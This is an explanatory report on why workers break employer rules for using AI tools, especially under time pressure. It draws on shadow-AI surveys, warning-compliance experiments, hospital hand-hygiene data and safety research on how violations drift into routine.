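# Designing AI usage rules that workers follow under time pressure

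## What AI usage rules ask of workers and how often they are broken

An AI usage rule is an instruction from an employer or other body on how people may use AI tools in their work. Such rules multiplied after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when staff began pasting work into public chatbots before their employers had decided whether to allow it. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools (software that produces text, images or code on request) after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). A few employers still ban the tools outright. Most employers with a rule allow AI under conditions, which fall into five common kinds.

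- A tool rule sets which AI tools staff may use. A sales assistant may draft emails in the chatbot that the company licenses, but not in a personal ChatGPT account.
- A data rule sets what staff may enter. A payroll clerk may ask for help with a spreadsheet formula but may not paste in the sheet of names and salaries.
- A checking rule obliges a person to verify AI output before using it. An analyst who has a chatbot summarise a contract must compare every date in the summary with the contract itself.
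- A disclosure rule obliges a person to say when AI helped. A consultant adds a line to a client report stating that AI drafted the market overview.
- An approval rule requires permission first. A recruiter who wants AI to rank job applicants must ask the legal department before the first CV goes in.

In the Thomson Reuters Institute article *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) advises public agencies to decide at least which tools they approve, what data staff may enter and who is responsible for reviewing the output. All five kinds of rule can apply to a single task. The recruiter has to get permission, use an approved tool, remove personal details from the CVs, check the ranking and send the hiring manager a note, and the deadline may not have allowed time for any of these steps.

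### Violations, errors and shadow AI

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm, while an error is unintended. A payroll clerk who knowingly breaks a rule by pasting the salary sheet into an AI tool because the monthly run closes in ten minutes commits a violation. A colleague who pastes it in without noticing a hidden column of names commits an error. Workers are under time pressure when they have less time than the task and its rules together require, so a deadline can leave enough time for the task but not for the checking as well.

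The compliance rate is the share of times that workers follow a rule when it applies. It counts occasions rather than people, so it differs from nearly every figure that surveys of AI use report.

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. The term comes from "shadow IT", the older name for software and devices that staff adopt without the IT department's consent. Canale and Soulis describe shadow IT as mostly well-intentioned, since employees adopt the tools to get their work done. They also point out that shadow AI now includes agents as well as browser chatbots. Agents are programs in which a language model takes actions on the worker's computer with the worker's access rights.

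### How many workers report breaking a rule

The broadest evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study conducted with and partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, the researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of whom were working. They matched the national samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, and the answers were anonymous.

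The study asked employees who used AI how often, at work, they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Of those who answered, 56% chose never, 13% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often. The much-quoted 44% combines the last two groups. It is a share of AI users, but Canale and Soulis, for instance, cite it as a share of employees. Since 27% of employees in the study never used AI at work, the share of all employees is roughly 32%.

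The same list covered acts that data, checking and disclosure rules commonly forbid. About 48% of AI users had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public AI tool, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. There is less evidence on approval. In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper of American desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work, 41% said they told their manager or asked permission before using it (Security Magazine, 2025). None of these four figures is a violation rate, because a worker who skips a check breaks a rule only if the employer requires that check.

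Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees for it in October 2025. Microsoft's announcement describes the sample but does not print the question, so it is unclear whether "unapproved" meant a tool the employer had refused or one it had never considered.

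PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, surveyed 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States, all outside IT and at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Wakefield Research collected the answers between 9 and 20 April 2026. *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that, among respondents who had ever used AI in their job, 66% had used AI tools at work "even though they believed they were not allowed under company policies". The title omits that the figure covers only people who had used AI in their job. The survey's wording comes closer to the definition of a violation than Microsoft's does, because it requires workers to have believed that a rule prohibited what they were doing.

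### Why the figures differ

Comparing surveys from one country rules out national differences as a reason for their results to vary. Three organisations surveyed British workers within about eight months. PagerDuty's *63% of UK Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services* (2026) reports the answers of its 250 British respondents. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Two press accounts, Woollacott's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (2026) and Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), lead with different figures from the Deloitte data.

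| Survey | What the respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work, at any time | 71% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | Used AI at work while believing that company policy forbade it | 63% |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Used an unapproved consumer AI tool every week | 51% |
| Deloitte, May–June 2026, in Woollacott | Used generative AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% |
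| Deloitte, May–June 2026, in Claims Journal | Used an AI tool that the employer had banned or would disapprove of | almost 10% |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from whether workers were asked about using tools their employer hadn't approved, using tools without their employer's knowledge, or using tools their employer had banned. Within Deloitte's single sample, the figure is 31% for secret use and under 10% for banned tools. The period also matters, and Microsoft's figure is 20 points lower for weekly use than for having ever used such tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey by the office-technology company Ricoh, which measured monthly use and found that half of workers used unapproved tools.

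Question wording cannot explain all the differences between surveys. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of workers had used generative AI for work, while in Microsoft's, seven months earlier, 71% had used *unapproved* AI. Both figures cannot hold for the same population unless many people stopped using AI in between or the two groups of respondents understood "AI tool" very differently. More likely, one sample included a larger share of people who already use AI. A margin of error doesn't account for that kind of difference. PagerDuty reports one of 2.8 percentage points for its full sample, but this covers only random sampling error, not who agrees to fill in an online survey about AI.

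Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may understate the problem, because people like to look good even in an anonymous survey. PagerDuty's 66% could also be too high, because it would include workers who used a tool they wrongly believed their company had forbidden.

Computer records don't depend on workers' memory or candour, but they have gaps too. The data security firm Cyberhaven tracks how data moves inside several hundred client and other companies. Claims Journal reports that, by Cyberhaven's count, one in three employees accessed AI tools through a personal account, and nearly 40% of exchanges with AI involved sensitive data. Such records miss questions that workers type into their own phones. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in the same article, notes that employers often have no evidence of that kind of use, and David Chismon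 of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that IT security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture."

Many of these surveys come from companies with something to sell to worried employers. Microsoft, which sells enterprise-grade AI, quotes its UK chief executive in its announcement as saying that "only enterprise-grade AI" offers both the functions that staff want and the security that organisations need. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), PagerDuty's account of its own survey, ends by advising executives to steer staff towards "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". Anagram, a security training company, reported that 45% of workers had used banned AI tools, according to HR Dive. Deloitte's figure was under 10%, even though it also covered tools that were only discouraged. Sellers choose which questions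 to ask and which answers to put in the headline, and a broad question about "unapproved" tools makes a better headline than a narrow one about banned tools. None of this proves that anyone distorted the numbers, and Deloitte sells advice on AI as well.

The largest difficulty is that using an unapproved tool often breaks no rule. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees whether their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, 34% reported one that guided its use and 6% one that banned it. Another 41% said there was none, and 19% did not know. Even among employees who reported no policy, 33% described behaviour that the researchers class as contravening policy, such as uploading company information or copyrighted material to a public tool. Some of these employees may have broken no rule, though others may have broken a confidentiality rule that predates ChatGPT.

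Rule-breaking is also hard to count because some employees use unapproved AI tools with their manager's consent, which is hardly defiance of the employer. In August 2025 the news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed American adults, and 59% said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved, MarketingProfs reports. Of the people using such tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of them, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Among all respondents, 23% said their company had no official policy on using AI tools.

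Written policies have probably spread since then, at least in large firms. In PagerDuty's 2026 survey, 86% of respondents believed their company had policies for AI tools. The lack of a rule is therefore a weaker explanation at such companies than it was in early 2025.

Rule-breaking is common enough that no employer should assume its own staff are the exception. The 44% from Gillespie and colleagues comes from the best sample and a published question, but it is also the oldest of the main figures. The surveys do not support much more precision, and none of them yields a compliance rate, so the same survey result can reflect a small problem or a serious one. Suppose that 100 workers each meet a tool rule 200 times a year. If 66 of them break it once, the survey figure will be 66% and the compliance rate will be 99.7%. If the same 66 break it every second time, the survey figure will still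 be 66%, but the compliance rate will be 67%.

### Four reasons for not following a rule

The counts also lump together people who departed from a rule for quite different reasons.

Some workers do not know the rules. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% of employees who used AI had at some point used it without knowing whether they were allowed to.

Other workers know that a rule exists but do not understand what it requires. A rule against entering "confidential information" leaves a payroll clerk to guess whether salaries without names count. Murray points to a similar grey area when people use a private chatbot to build their general knowledge and then draw on that knowledge at work. Only 21% of 1,020 employees in a May 2026 survey said their employer had given them clear AI guidelines for their role, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

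A worker may also understand the rule but not have time to follow it. The analyst who has twenty minutes to summarise a forty-page contract cannot also check every date in the summary. TechRound reports that the staffing company SThree found 17% of British technology workers would struggle to meet their deadlines without unauthorised AI tools.

And some workers could comply but choose not to. In Anagram's survey, 40% said they would knowingly break company policy to finish a task faster. HRD's *Employees eye shortcuts despite company AI rules, report says* reports that 52% of American employees surveyed by the security company CalypsoAI said they would use AI to ease their workload even if it was against policy. Both questions measure willingness, which is easier to express than to act on.

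By the definitions above, workers who don't know a rule or misunderstand it make errors, while those who choose to ignore it commit violations. The analyst with twenty minutes doesn't fit neatly into either group. Skipping the check is deliberate, so it counts as a violation, but the employer set both the rule and the deadline that left no time to follow it. A reminder may be enough for a worker who has never heard of the rule, and clearer wording may be enough for the payroll clerk, but neither gives the analyst more time.

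## How time pressure changes compliance

Few deadlines rule out compliance as completely as the analyst's twenty minutes for a forty-page contract. More often, the worker could follow the rule but would have to finish later, produce a rougher draft or work late. Whether she follows it then depends on what she notices, remembers and decides under time pressure. Experiments show that time pressure makes people less likely to comply, and workplace records suggest the same.

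### Where a hurried worker loses the rule

Researchers who study safety warnings have long dealt with a similar problem, in which one person writes an instruction and someone busy with another task has to act on it. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a series of stages between a warning and a person's behaviour. The person must pay attention to the warning, understand it, reconcile it with what they already believe, and be motivated enough to act. If any stage fails, the warning may change nothing.

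A worker in a hurry may never notice the rule. Wogalter and colleagues put noticeability first because a warning has to reach people who are concentrating on another task. They also report that the more often people see a warning, the less likely they are to notice it. A payroll clerk who has opened the same chatbot every day for a year and seen the same notice about confidential data has probably stopped reading it, and is even less likely to read it ten minutes before the monthly payroll closes.

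People who have read a rule may also not have it in mind when it applies. *Effects of concurrent cognitive task loading on warning compliance behavior* reports an experiment in which participants installed an external disk drive in a computer. The manual told them to turn the computer off, touch a metal connector to discharge static electricity, and eject a transport disk from the drive. Some participants had to answer addition problems aloud as they worked. Those given double-digit sums followed the static instruction less often than those given single-digit sums or none. The result is modest, because only one of the three instructions showed a clear drop, and the experimenters varied mental load, not time. Still, people working to a deadline often have more than one thing on their minds, so the result may apply to them.

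A worker may also remember the rule but decide to skip it because of the deadline. Meireles (2015), in *Effect of Time Pressure in Behavioural Compliance with Warnings*, a master's thesis in ergonomics from the University of Lisbon, treats motivation as partly a balance between what a person gives up by complying and what they risk by not complying. A deadline makes complying harder, because an analyst can spare fifteen minutes for checking more easily on a quiet afternoon than when a client is waiting. The risk of skipping the check, that a date in the summary is wrong and somebody finds out, is uncertain and lies in the future. Meireles also cites research in which people took more risks under time pressure, which would make them even more likely to skip the check.

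A well-timed reminder can help a worker follow a rule they have overlooked or forgotten, but it gives no new information to a worker who has already decided not to follow the rule.

### Deadlines in the laboratory

*The Influence of Time Stress and Location on Behavioral Warning Compliance* (Wogalter et al., 1998) reports the most direct test of how time pressure changes compliance, in two experiments. In the first, participants weighed and measured chemicals that looked hazardous but were safe. The researchers recorded whether participants followed a warning to wear a mask and gloves.

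The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Under high stress, participants had a time limit, and the experimenter stood beside them and appeared to be monitoring their work. Under low stress, they had as long as they needed, and the experimenter stood at a distance, out of view. The warning was either on a posted sign or in the task instructions. Compliance was significantly higher among participants who worked under low stress and had the warning in their instructions. The instructions probably worked better than the sign because even a hurried person has to read them to do the task.

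High stress in the first experiment meant both a time limit and an onlooker, so either could have lowered compliance. To separate the two, the second experiment put some participants under time pressure and not others, and the experimenter watched only some of each group. Time pressure significantly reduced compliance. Being watched raised it slightly, but the difference could have been chance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether watching has an effect. The onlooker is still an unlikely cause of the drop in the first experiment, because the effect of being watched, if any, was to raise compliance.

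These results are strong evidence that time pressure caused the difference, because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without it. The hurried participants are therefore unlikely to have been more careless to begin with.

Meireles measured how large the effect can be in an experiment with a similar design. She recruited 50 unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 30 on a university campus and randomly assigned 27 to work under time pressure and 23 to work without it. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and walked through a building on a routine safety check. They had to follow signs on the walls to press six buttons, for instance to switch on a fire detector or shut off the gas. The pressure group had four and a half minutes, and a recorded voice announced the time left every five seconds.

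Participants under time pressure pressed 71% of the buttons, compared with 85% for those without it. If time pressure made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

| Button | Pressed without time pressure | Pressed under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detector | 78% | 56% |
| Disinfection system | 70% | 48% |
| Security system | 70% | 52% |
| Gas valve | 96% | 81% |
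| Air extractor | 96% | 93% |
| Power to the machine room | 100% | 96% |

With so few participants, the differences for individual buttons are not statistically significant, so they can only suggest where time pressure reduced compliance. Nearly everyone in both groups pressed the air extractor button, which was the only way to open the warehouse door. Compliance fell most for the fire detector and the disinfection system, which participants could ignore and still carry on with the task. Workers under time pressure seem more likely to follow a rule when they cannot get to the next step without following it.

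A voice that interrupts every five seconds distracts people as well as putting them under time pressure, so some of the 14-point gap may come from the interruptions. The participants were also campus volunteers. Sattler, Lippy and Jordan (1997), in *Hazard Communication*, a review for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, also list lower compliance under higher stress among the findings of research on warnings, but they criticise much of that research for using college students instead of workers.

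Marc Green, a specialist in human factors, has a different objection, which is to studies that ask people what they intend to do. On his site Visual Expert, he writes that people who tell an experimenter they would comply with a warning lose nothing by saying so and have no work schedule to keep. Wogalter and Meireles avoid most of this problem, since both measured what people did and gave some of them a time limit. But nobody in the chemistry task stood to lose a client or a bonus by finishing late, so a real deadline could well lower compliance more than a laboratory one. Experience may have the opposite effect, because a technician who puts on gloves every morning hardly has to think about it. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in an office.

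### Compliance over a hospital shift

Laboratory sessions are short, but pressure at work can build up over a day. The largest study of how this affects compliance comes from hospitals, where staff should, under guidelines, clean their hands when they enter and leave a patient's room. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 13.7 million occasions for hand cleaning among 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals.

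The data came from the company Proventix, according to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. Badges tracked the caregivers' locations, and devices on the soap and sanitiser dispensers registered whether they cleaned their hands. The caregivers knew they were being monitored. Because the system counted the occasions for hand cleaning, it gives an actual compliance rate.

Caregivers cleaned their hands on about 43% of occasions in the first hour of work and 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015). The more widely quoted fall of 8.7 points is Dai and colleagues' regression estimate for a typical 12-hour shift. The raw fall is nearly as large, at about 8 points, so the decline is not a product of the model. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton that neither the time of day, the particular shift,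 nor the individual caregiver explains the decline.

Compliance dropped further during more intense shifts. It rose again after longer breaks between shifts, especially among caregivers who had ended their previous shift with low compliance. Compliance fell faster during a shift among caregivers who had worked more hours in the preceding week, and a longer break raised it more.

The study did not randomly assign caregivers to different points in a shift, so it cannot establish cause as an experiment can. Reverse causation can still be ruled out, because skipping the sanitiser does not affect the time of day. Differences between careful and careless people also cannot explain why the same people comply less as their shift goes on. A change in the work itself is harder to rule out. For instance, the last hour of a shift may include more brief visits to patients' rooms, and people may be less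 inclined to clean their hands for those.

Hours into a shift also measure tiredness more than time pressure, since a caregiver can be exhausted with nothing urgent to do. The result for intense shifts is better evidence about time pressure, because a person with more to do each hour has less time to follow a rule, though busy shifts probably differ from quiet ones in other ways too. The hospital data are best read as support for the experiments from a very large set of observations in a real workplace.

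The researchers' own explanation was depleted self-control. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *safety not guaranteed* describes this as a "self-regulatory muscle" that weakens with use and recovers with rest. Psychologists have since lost much of their confidence in the theory. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had repeated a standard depletion experiment and found an effect close to zero. An even larger replication by Vohs and colleagues in 2021 found little more.

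The decline in hand cleaning does not depend on that theory. Dai and colleagues also drew on research showing that people with heavy demands protect their main task and neglect what they see as secondary. Caregivers tend to see treating the patient as their job and cleaning their hands as an addition to it, so a tired or busy caregiver could put treatment first without running low on willpower.

Caregivers missed 57% of the occasions for hand cleaning at the start of a shift and 65% in the last hour, so most of the misses had causes other than the length of the shift. An employer that relieved all the pressure on its staff should therefore expect better, but not full, compliance with its AI rules.

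Even so, a small fall in compliance can do considerable harm when a rule applies millions of times. According to AHRQ PSNet, the researchers estimated that the decline could lead to 600,000 additional infections a year in the United States. That figure is an extrapolation that relies on the link between hand cleaning and infection found in a study of Swiss hospitals.

### Security rules on stressful days

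In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, an article for managers, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees in a wide range of industries to report, over ten workdays, their daily stress and whether they had followed cybersecurity policies. They also interviewed 36 professionals whom the Covid-19 pandemic had forced to work from home.

Over the ten days, 67% of the participants reported failing to follow the policies fully at least once. On average, they reported failing to comply in one of every 20 job tasks.

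The three most common reasons workers knowingly broke a rule were to do their own tasks better, to get something they needed and to help others get their work done. Together these accounted for 85% of cases, while a wish to cause harm accounted for 3%. About 18% of violations were attempts to help a colleague, a motive rule-makers will miss if they think only of individual laziness.

People were substantially more likely to break a rule knowingly on days when they reported more stress. Following the same people from day to day has an advantage over a single survey, which might find that stressed employees break more rules only because disorganised people are both stressed and careless. Disorganisation does not so easily explain why the same person complies on Monday and not on Thursday.

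The link between stress and lapses is still a correlation between self-reports. Someone who had a bad day may remember more of that day's lapses, or may be stressed because of a lapse. Self-reports also leave out rules that workers broke without knowing it, as Posey and Shoss acknowledge.

Stress is also broader than time pressure. The participants' stress came partly from conflicts with family life and fear for their jobs, and longer deadlines would relieve neither. But the security rules were a source of stress too. Participants broke them more often when they feared that complying would slow down their work or cost them additional time and effort.

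### Which AI usage rules a deadline threatens most

The 8.7-point decline in hand cleaning can't be reliably converted into a figure for AI rules. But Dai expects the decline to extend to other secondary tasks that require self-control, especially where people constantly switch between those tasks and their main work. Much office work with AI fits that description. The sales assistant's main work is sending the email, and choosing the approved tool, removing the customer's name and rereading the draft all interrupt it.

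If caregivers become less willing to clean their hands as a shift wears on, an analyst with a deadline is probably even less willing to check an AI summary against a contract. Cleaning hands takes seconds and is the same every time, and a caregiver at the door of a patient's room can easily tell that the rule applies. Checking the summary can take half an hour, takes longer the more the chatbot has written, and requires the analyst to judge when she has checked enough.

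She also has less at stake personally. In the chemistry experiment, the mask and gloves appeared to protect the participants' own lungs and hands. AI usage rules mostly protect the employer, its customers and the people whose data it holds. An employee who breaks one risks discipline only if somebody finds out.

Breaking a rule about tools can itself be the quickest way to meet a deadline. Using a forbidden chatbot may save a worker an afternoon, whereas leaving off the gloves saved a participant only a moment. A deadline therefore increases both the burden of complying and the benefit of breaking the rule, unless the approved tool is just as fast. In the SThree and Anagram surveys, some workers said they needed unauthorised tools to meet deadlines or would break policy to finish faster. These answers fit this account but don't test it, because neither survey compares the same worker's behaviour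 under tight and loose deadlines.

An employer that already logs AI use could make that comparison by matching the logs to project deadlines. It would learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra time for checking and counting how many errors in AI output every team caught.

Data rules vary in how much time they take. Keeping the salary sheet out of a chatbot takes none, but a clerk who wants the chatbot's help with the sheet has to remove the names first, which is extra work. Approval rules depend on somebody else's schedule. An analyst can check AI output faster, though less well, but a recruiter who needs an answer from the legal department cannot make it arrive any sooner. If the deadline comes first, the recruiter must miss it, rank the applicants without AI, or go ahead without permission.

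Time pressure should reduce compliance with disclosure rules least, because a line at the foot of a client report takes ten seconds to write. A rushed consultant may forget it. But many AI users told Gillespie and colleagues that they had avoided revealing their use, and lack of time is a poor explanation for that.

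## How breaking a rule becomes routine

Researchers who study safety in railway yards, factories and hospitals often explain habitual rule-breaking as drift, in which a shortcut that people first take under pressure gradually becomes the normal way of working. Drift can explain why an analyst who first skipped a check on a busy afternoon still skips it in a quiet week, when she has no deadline, and why a colleague who joined last month has never done it.

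### Types of violation

Safety researchers classify violations by the circumstances that lead to them. *Bending The Rules*, a conference paper by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues on the oil and gas industry (about 1998), describes four types of deliberate violation. This report adds the AI examples.

- Routine violations are common practice in a group, whose members see little risk in them and may no longer notice them. A sales team sends AI-drafted emails without rereading them, although the rule says that a person must read each one.
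- Situational violations happen when working conditions make a rule hard to follow, for instance because of time pressure, too few staff or missing equipment. A recruiter runs CVs through an AI tool without permission because the shortlist is due and the legal department hasn't replied.
- Exceptional violations are rare and happen in unusual circumstances, such as an emergency. While the company's website is down at three in the morning, an engineer pastes logs containing customer data into a public chatbot.
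- Optimising violations come from a wish to relieve boredom, impress others or test the limits. An analyst tired of monthly reports feeds one into an unapproved model to see what it can do.

British railway shunters, who coupled and uncoupled wagons in rail yards, are a standard example of situational violation. British Rail forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing one set towards another. But according to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008), the coupling was sometimes too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only as the wagons met. The only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them as they met, and shunters died between the buffers every year.

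In *Not Working to Rule* (1998), Lawton asked 36 British railway shunters to rate reasons for breaking the rules. The reasons they rated as important included a quicker way of working, a lack of time and a heavy workload. Lawton concluded that most violations were well-meant attempts to get the job done. The sample was small and came from one occupation, so the study can't show how common each reason is elsewhere, and people explaining their own violations may be more willing to mention workload than laziness. Still, the remote employees Posey and Shoss surveyed more than twenty years later gave similar reasons.

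Reason describes how people first break a rule because they see no other way to do the job, then find that the forbidden way is easier and make it a habit. The recruiter who once went ahead without consulting the legal department and got a good shortlist may not consult it next time, even with a week to spare.

### What predicted violations on North Sea platforms

Hudson and colleagues report a study of 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea. Four factors predicted how much a worker broke the rules:

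- expecting that the rules would have to be bent to get the work done
- feeling able and experienced enough to do the job without following the procedures closely, which the researchers call "powerfulness"
- seeing opportunities for shortcuts or better ways of working
- poor planning, which left people solving problems as they arose.

An analyst would score high on all four if she expected never to have time to check, trusted herself to spot a wrong date, knew of a faster tool and usually received contracts on the day they were due.

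Together, the factors accounted for 64% of the variance in violations, or nearly two-thirds of the differences between workers. Hudson and colleagues also tested the idea that people are lazy and break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. That model explained only 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total from 62% to 67%. (The paper gives both 62% and 64% for the four factors alone.)

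A figure of 64% is very high for research on behaviour, and part of it may come from overlap between the questions. Someone who often breaks rules will expect to break them again, so the expectation may result from past violations as well as lead to new ones. The workers probably also reported their own violations, in which case a frank worker would have admitted both to breaking rules and to expecting to do so again.

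The weak result for supervision and punishment doesn't carry over well to AI. Hudson and colleagues attribute it to the fact that Shell's companies had already dealt with those problems, so extra effort would achieve little. If all workers are well supervised, supervision can't explain why some break more rules than others. But few offices supervise chatbot use nearly as closely as an oil company supervises work near flammable gas.

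An earlier offshore study, which Hudson and colleagues also describe, suggests that counts of violations miss many people who would break a rule if they had reason to. About 44% of respondents reported breaking rules recently. Another 34% had not, but their answers suggested they would have little difficulty doing so. Likewise, some staff who have never broken an AI data rule may never have needed AI help with a confidential file.

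### How a shortcut becomes normal practice

The best-known account of drift is *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997). It starts from the fact that no instruction settles every detail of a job. Workers try out small variations and discover which take less effort, while managers push for lower costs. Both pressures tend to move work towards the limit beyond which accidents happen, without anyone having to decide to work close to it.

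Workers start to drift from a rule when they take a shortcut that saves time. For example, an analyst might save half an hour by skimming an AI summary of a contract instead of checking every date against the contract itself.

Breaking a rule usually causes no harm, because most workplaces have more than one safeguard. Rasmussen argues that this makes drift hard to notice, since breaking one safeguard has no visible effect while the others work. Suppose that one summary in 50 contains a serious wrong date and that a lawyer who reads the summaries later catches nine in ten of those errors. Without the analyst's check, a serious error gets through once in 500 summaries. If the analyst produces five a week, that is about once in two years, and in the meantime the check will seem unnecessary to her.

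Now suppose the lawyer trusts the analyst and so stops checking too. A serious error then gets through about every ten weeks, even though the analyst has changed nothing. As Rasmussen argues, how far one person can safely depart from a rule depends on which safeguards other people have dropped. Hudson and colleagues add that people who break a rule almost always assume everyone else is following the rules.

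An analyst who skips checking the AI's output would hear about some of her mistakes. A payroll clerk who pastes salaries into a public chatbot gets a useful answer and probably never learns where the data went. It may therefore be harder to stop workers from routinely breaking data rules than from routinely skipping checks.

Time also makes a shortcut seem more acceptable. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) describes this process in hospitals, drawing on René Amalberti and colleagues' adaptation of Rasmussen's theory to health care. At first, staff under pressure know they are falling short of the standard, and they may return to it when the pressure eases. If the pressure lasts, the workarounds become entrenched, and if no harm is apparent or nobody measures it, they come to seem acceptable. The article is a viewpoint with no new measurements, but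 it implies that, under AI rules, extra time for checking should help more in the first busy month than after a year of skipped checks.

Then colleagues copy the shortcut. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 345 Chinese construction workers for *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* and found that workers were more likely to imitate their colleagues' routine violations than their situational ones. A colleague who habitually leaves off a harness shows that the crew accepts this, whereas one who works without a harness because none is available shows only that equipment is short.

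Routine violations seemed to spread mainly by making people feel more pressure to produce and more torn about following the rules. The same could easily happen in an office. If an analyst skips the checks and finishes six summaries while her colleague finishes four, he feels slow even if he doesn't know how she does it. But it's hard to tell from a questionnaire whether workers are copying each other. Workers on the same crew share deadlines and a foreman, and people who break rules may like to think that everyone does.

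Groups sometimes write their shortcuts down. Reason cites a survey of about 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, where 56% of operators and 51% of managers used informal accounts of how to do a job. Workers guarded these "black books" and passed them on to new members. Similarly, a new employee could learn a team's AI habits from a shared file of prompts that the IT department hasn't approved before reading the policy.

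Often, people notice the rule again only after an accident. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow instructions exactly, so an investigator can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized. According to Reason, the ship had only two officers to supervise three widely spaced operations. The captain assumed the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise, and management had refused a request for warning lights because of the cost. Rasmussen argues that people in different parts of the company had each tried to save money or time without seeing how their decisions combined.

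An accident with AI would usually be less dramatic. For example, a client might find a wrong date, and a manager who had praised the team's speed all year might then cite the checking rule in the AI policy.

### What managers say and what they reward

Managers can stop drift or encourage it, and a factory study shows how they may encourage it without changing the rules. Mascini's *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (2005) examines a Dutch factory with about 270 permanent staff that made coke, a fuel produced from coal. Mascini spent a month with its work shifts, then returned three years later to collect 104 questionnaires and conduct 69 interviews. Formally, production was never to undermine safety, and employees rated the importance of healthy and safe production at an average of 4.6 out of 5.

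Superiors told staff to make exceptions to the rules when production was at risk. One inspector described welding near gas, which normally required a permit, fire extinguishers and a carbon monoxide sample. When a breakdown made the job urgent, the crew took only the sample and started almost at once. He said people laughed when he raised such contradictions.

When a job went well despite a broken rule, people used that as an argument against the rule. An operator refused to be lowered into a large tank in a container meant for scaffold pipes, so his shift supervisor went down in it himself. Afterwards, the supervisor kept reminding the operator that the job had worked out fine.

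A head of sales who praises the team for doubling its email output, without asking whether anyone reread the emails, sends the message that skipping this check is acceptable. James Reason's list of beliefs that go with rule-breaking includes "They'll turn a blind eye" and "It's what they [the company] really want."

The best available sign that managers tolerate unapproved AI use is the Cybernews survey, in which most users of unapproved tools said they had their manager's support. But this support was reported by the workers, not the managers, and workers who use unapproved tools have a reason to believe their manager approves. Some of those managers may also have had the authority to allow the tools.

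Senior staff may favour speed over controls in their own work too. In the petrochemical survey, managers used informal procedures almost as often as operators. Hudson and colleagues suspect that managers and supervisors are especially prone to "powerfulness", the confidence that they can do without the procedure. Neither source concerns AI, but it is plausible that a director who trusts her own judgement will forward an unchecked AI summary and that her staff will notice.

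Workers face an added pressure with AI because some employers tell them to use it while restricting how. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and would come up in performance reviews. Such an instruction need not conflict with usage rules, since the employer can supply a tool that staff may use freely. It does conflict when the employer measures AI use or output but not whether staff do the required checks. If an employee must produce more with AI and also wait for permission to use it, only the first instruction affects her review.

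Lütke's memo is evidence that employers apply this pressure, but not that the pressure leads to violations. The evidence for that link comes from the industrial research, especially Hudson and colleagues' finding about people who expect to have to bend the rules. An employer could test the link by introducing a target for AI use in some teams before others and comparing how often each team used unapproved tools or skipped checks.

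### How well the evidence supports drift

Accident investigations are poor evidence of how often drift leads to harm. Investigators look for the broken rule behind a disaster, but rarely visit the many workplaces where people broke the same rule without harm. Mascini adds that knowing the outcome makes people judge earlier decisions too harshly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* mainly through documents written before the launch. In Mascini's summary, she concluded that the managers had conformed to the prevailing culture, including its insistence on scientific proof, whereas many people had blamed them for breaking safety rules for profit. He argues that research on organisations without accidents has the opposite bias, because researchers can credit good practice for what was partly luck.

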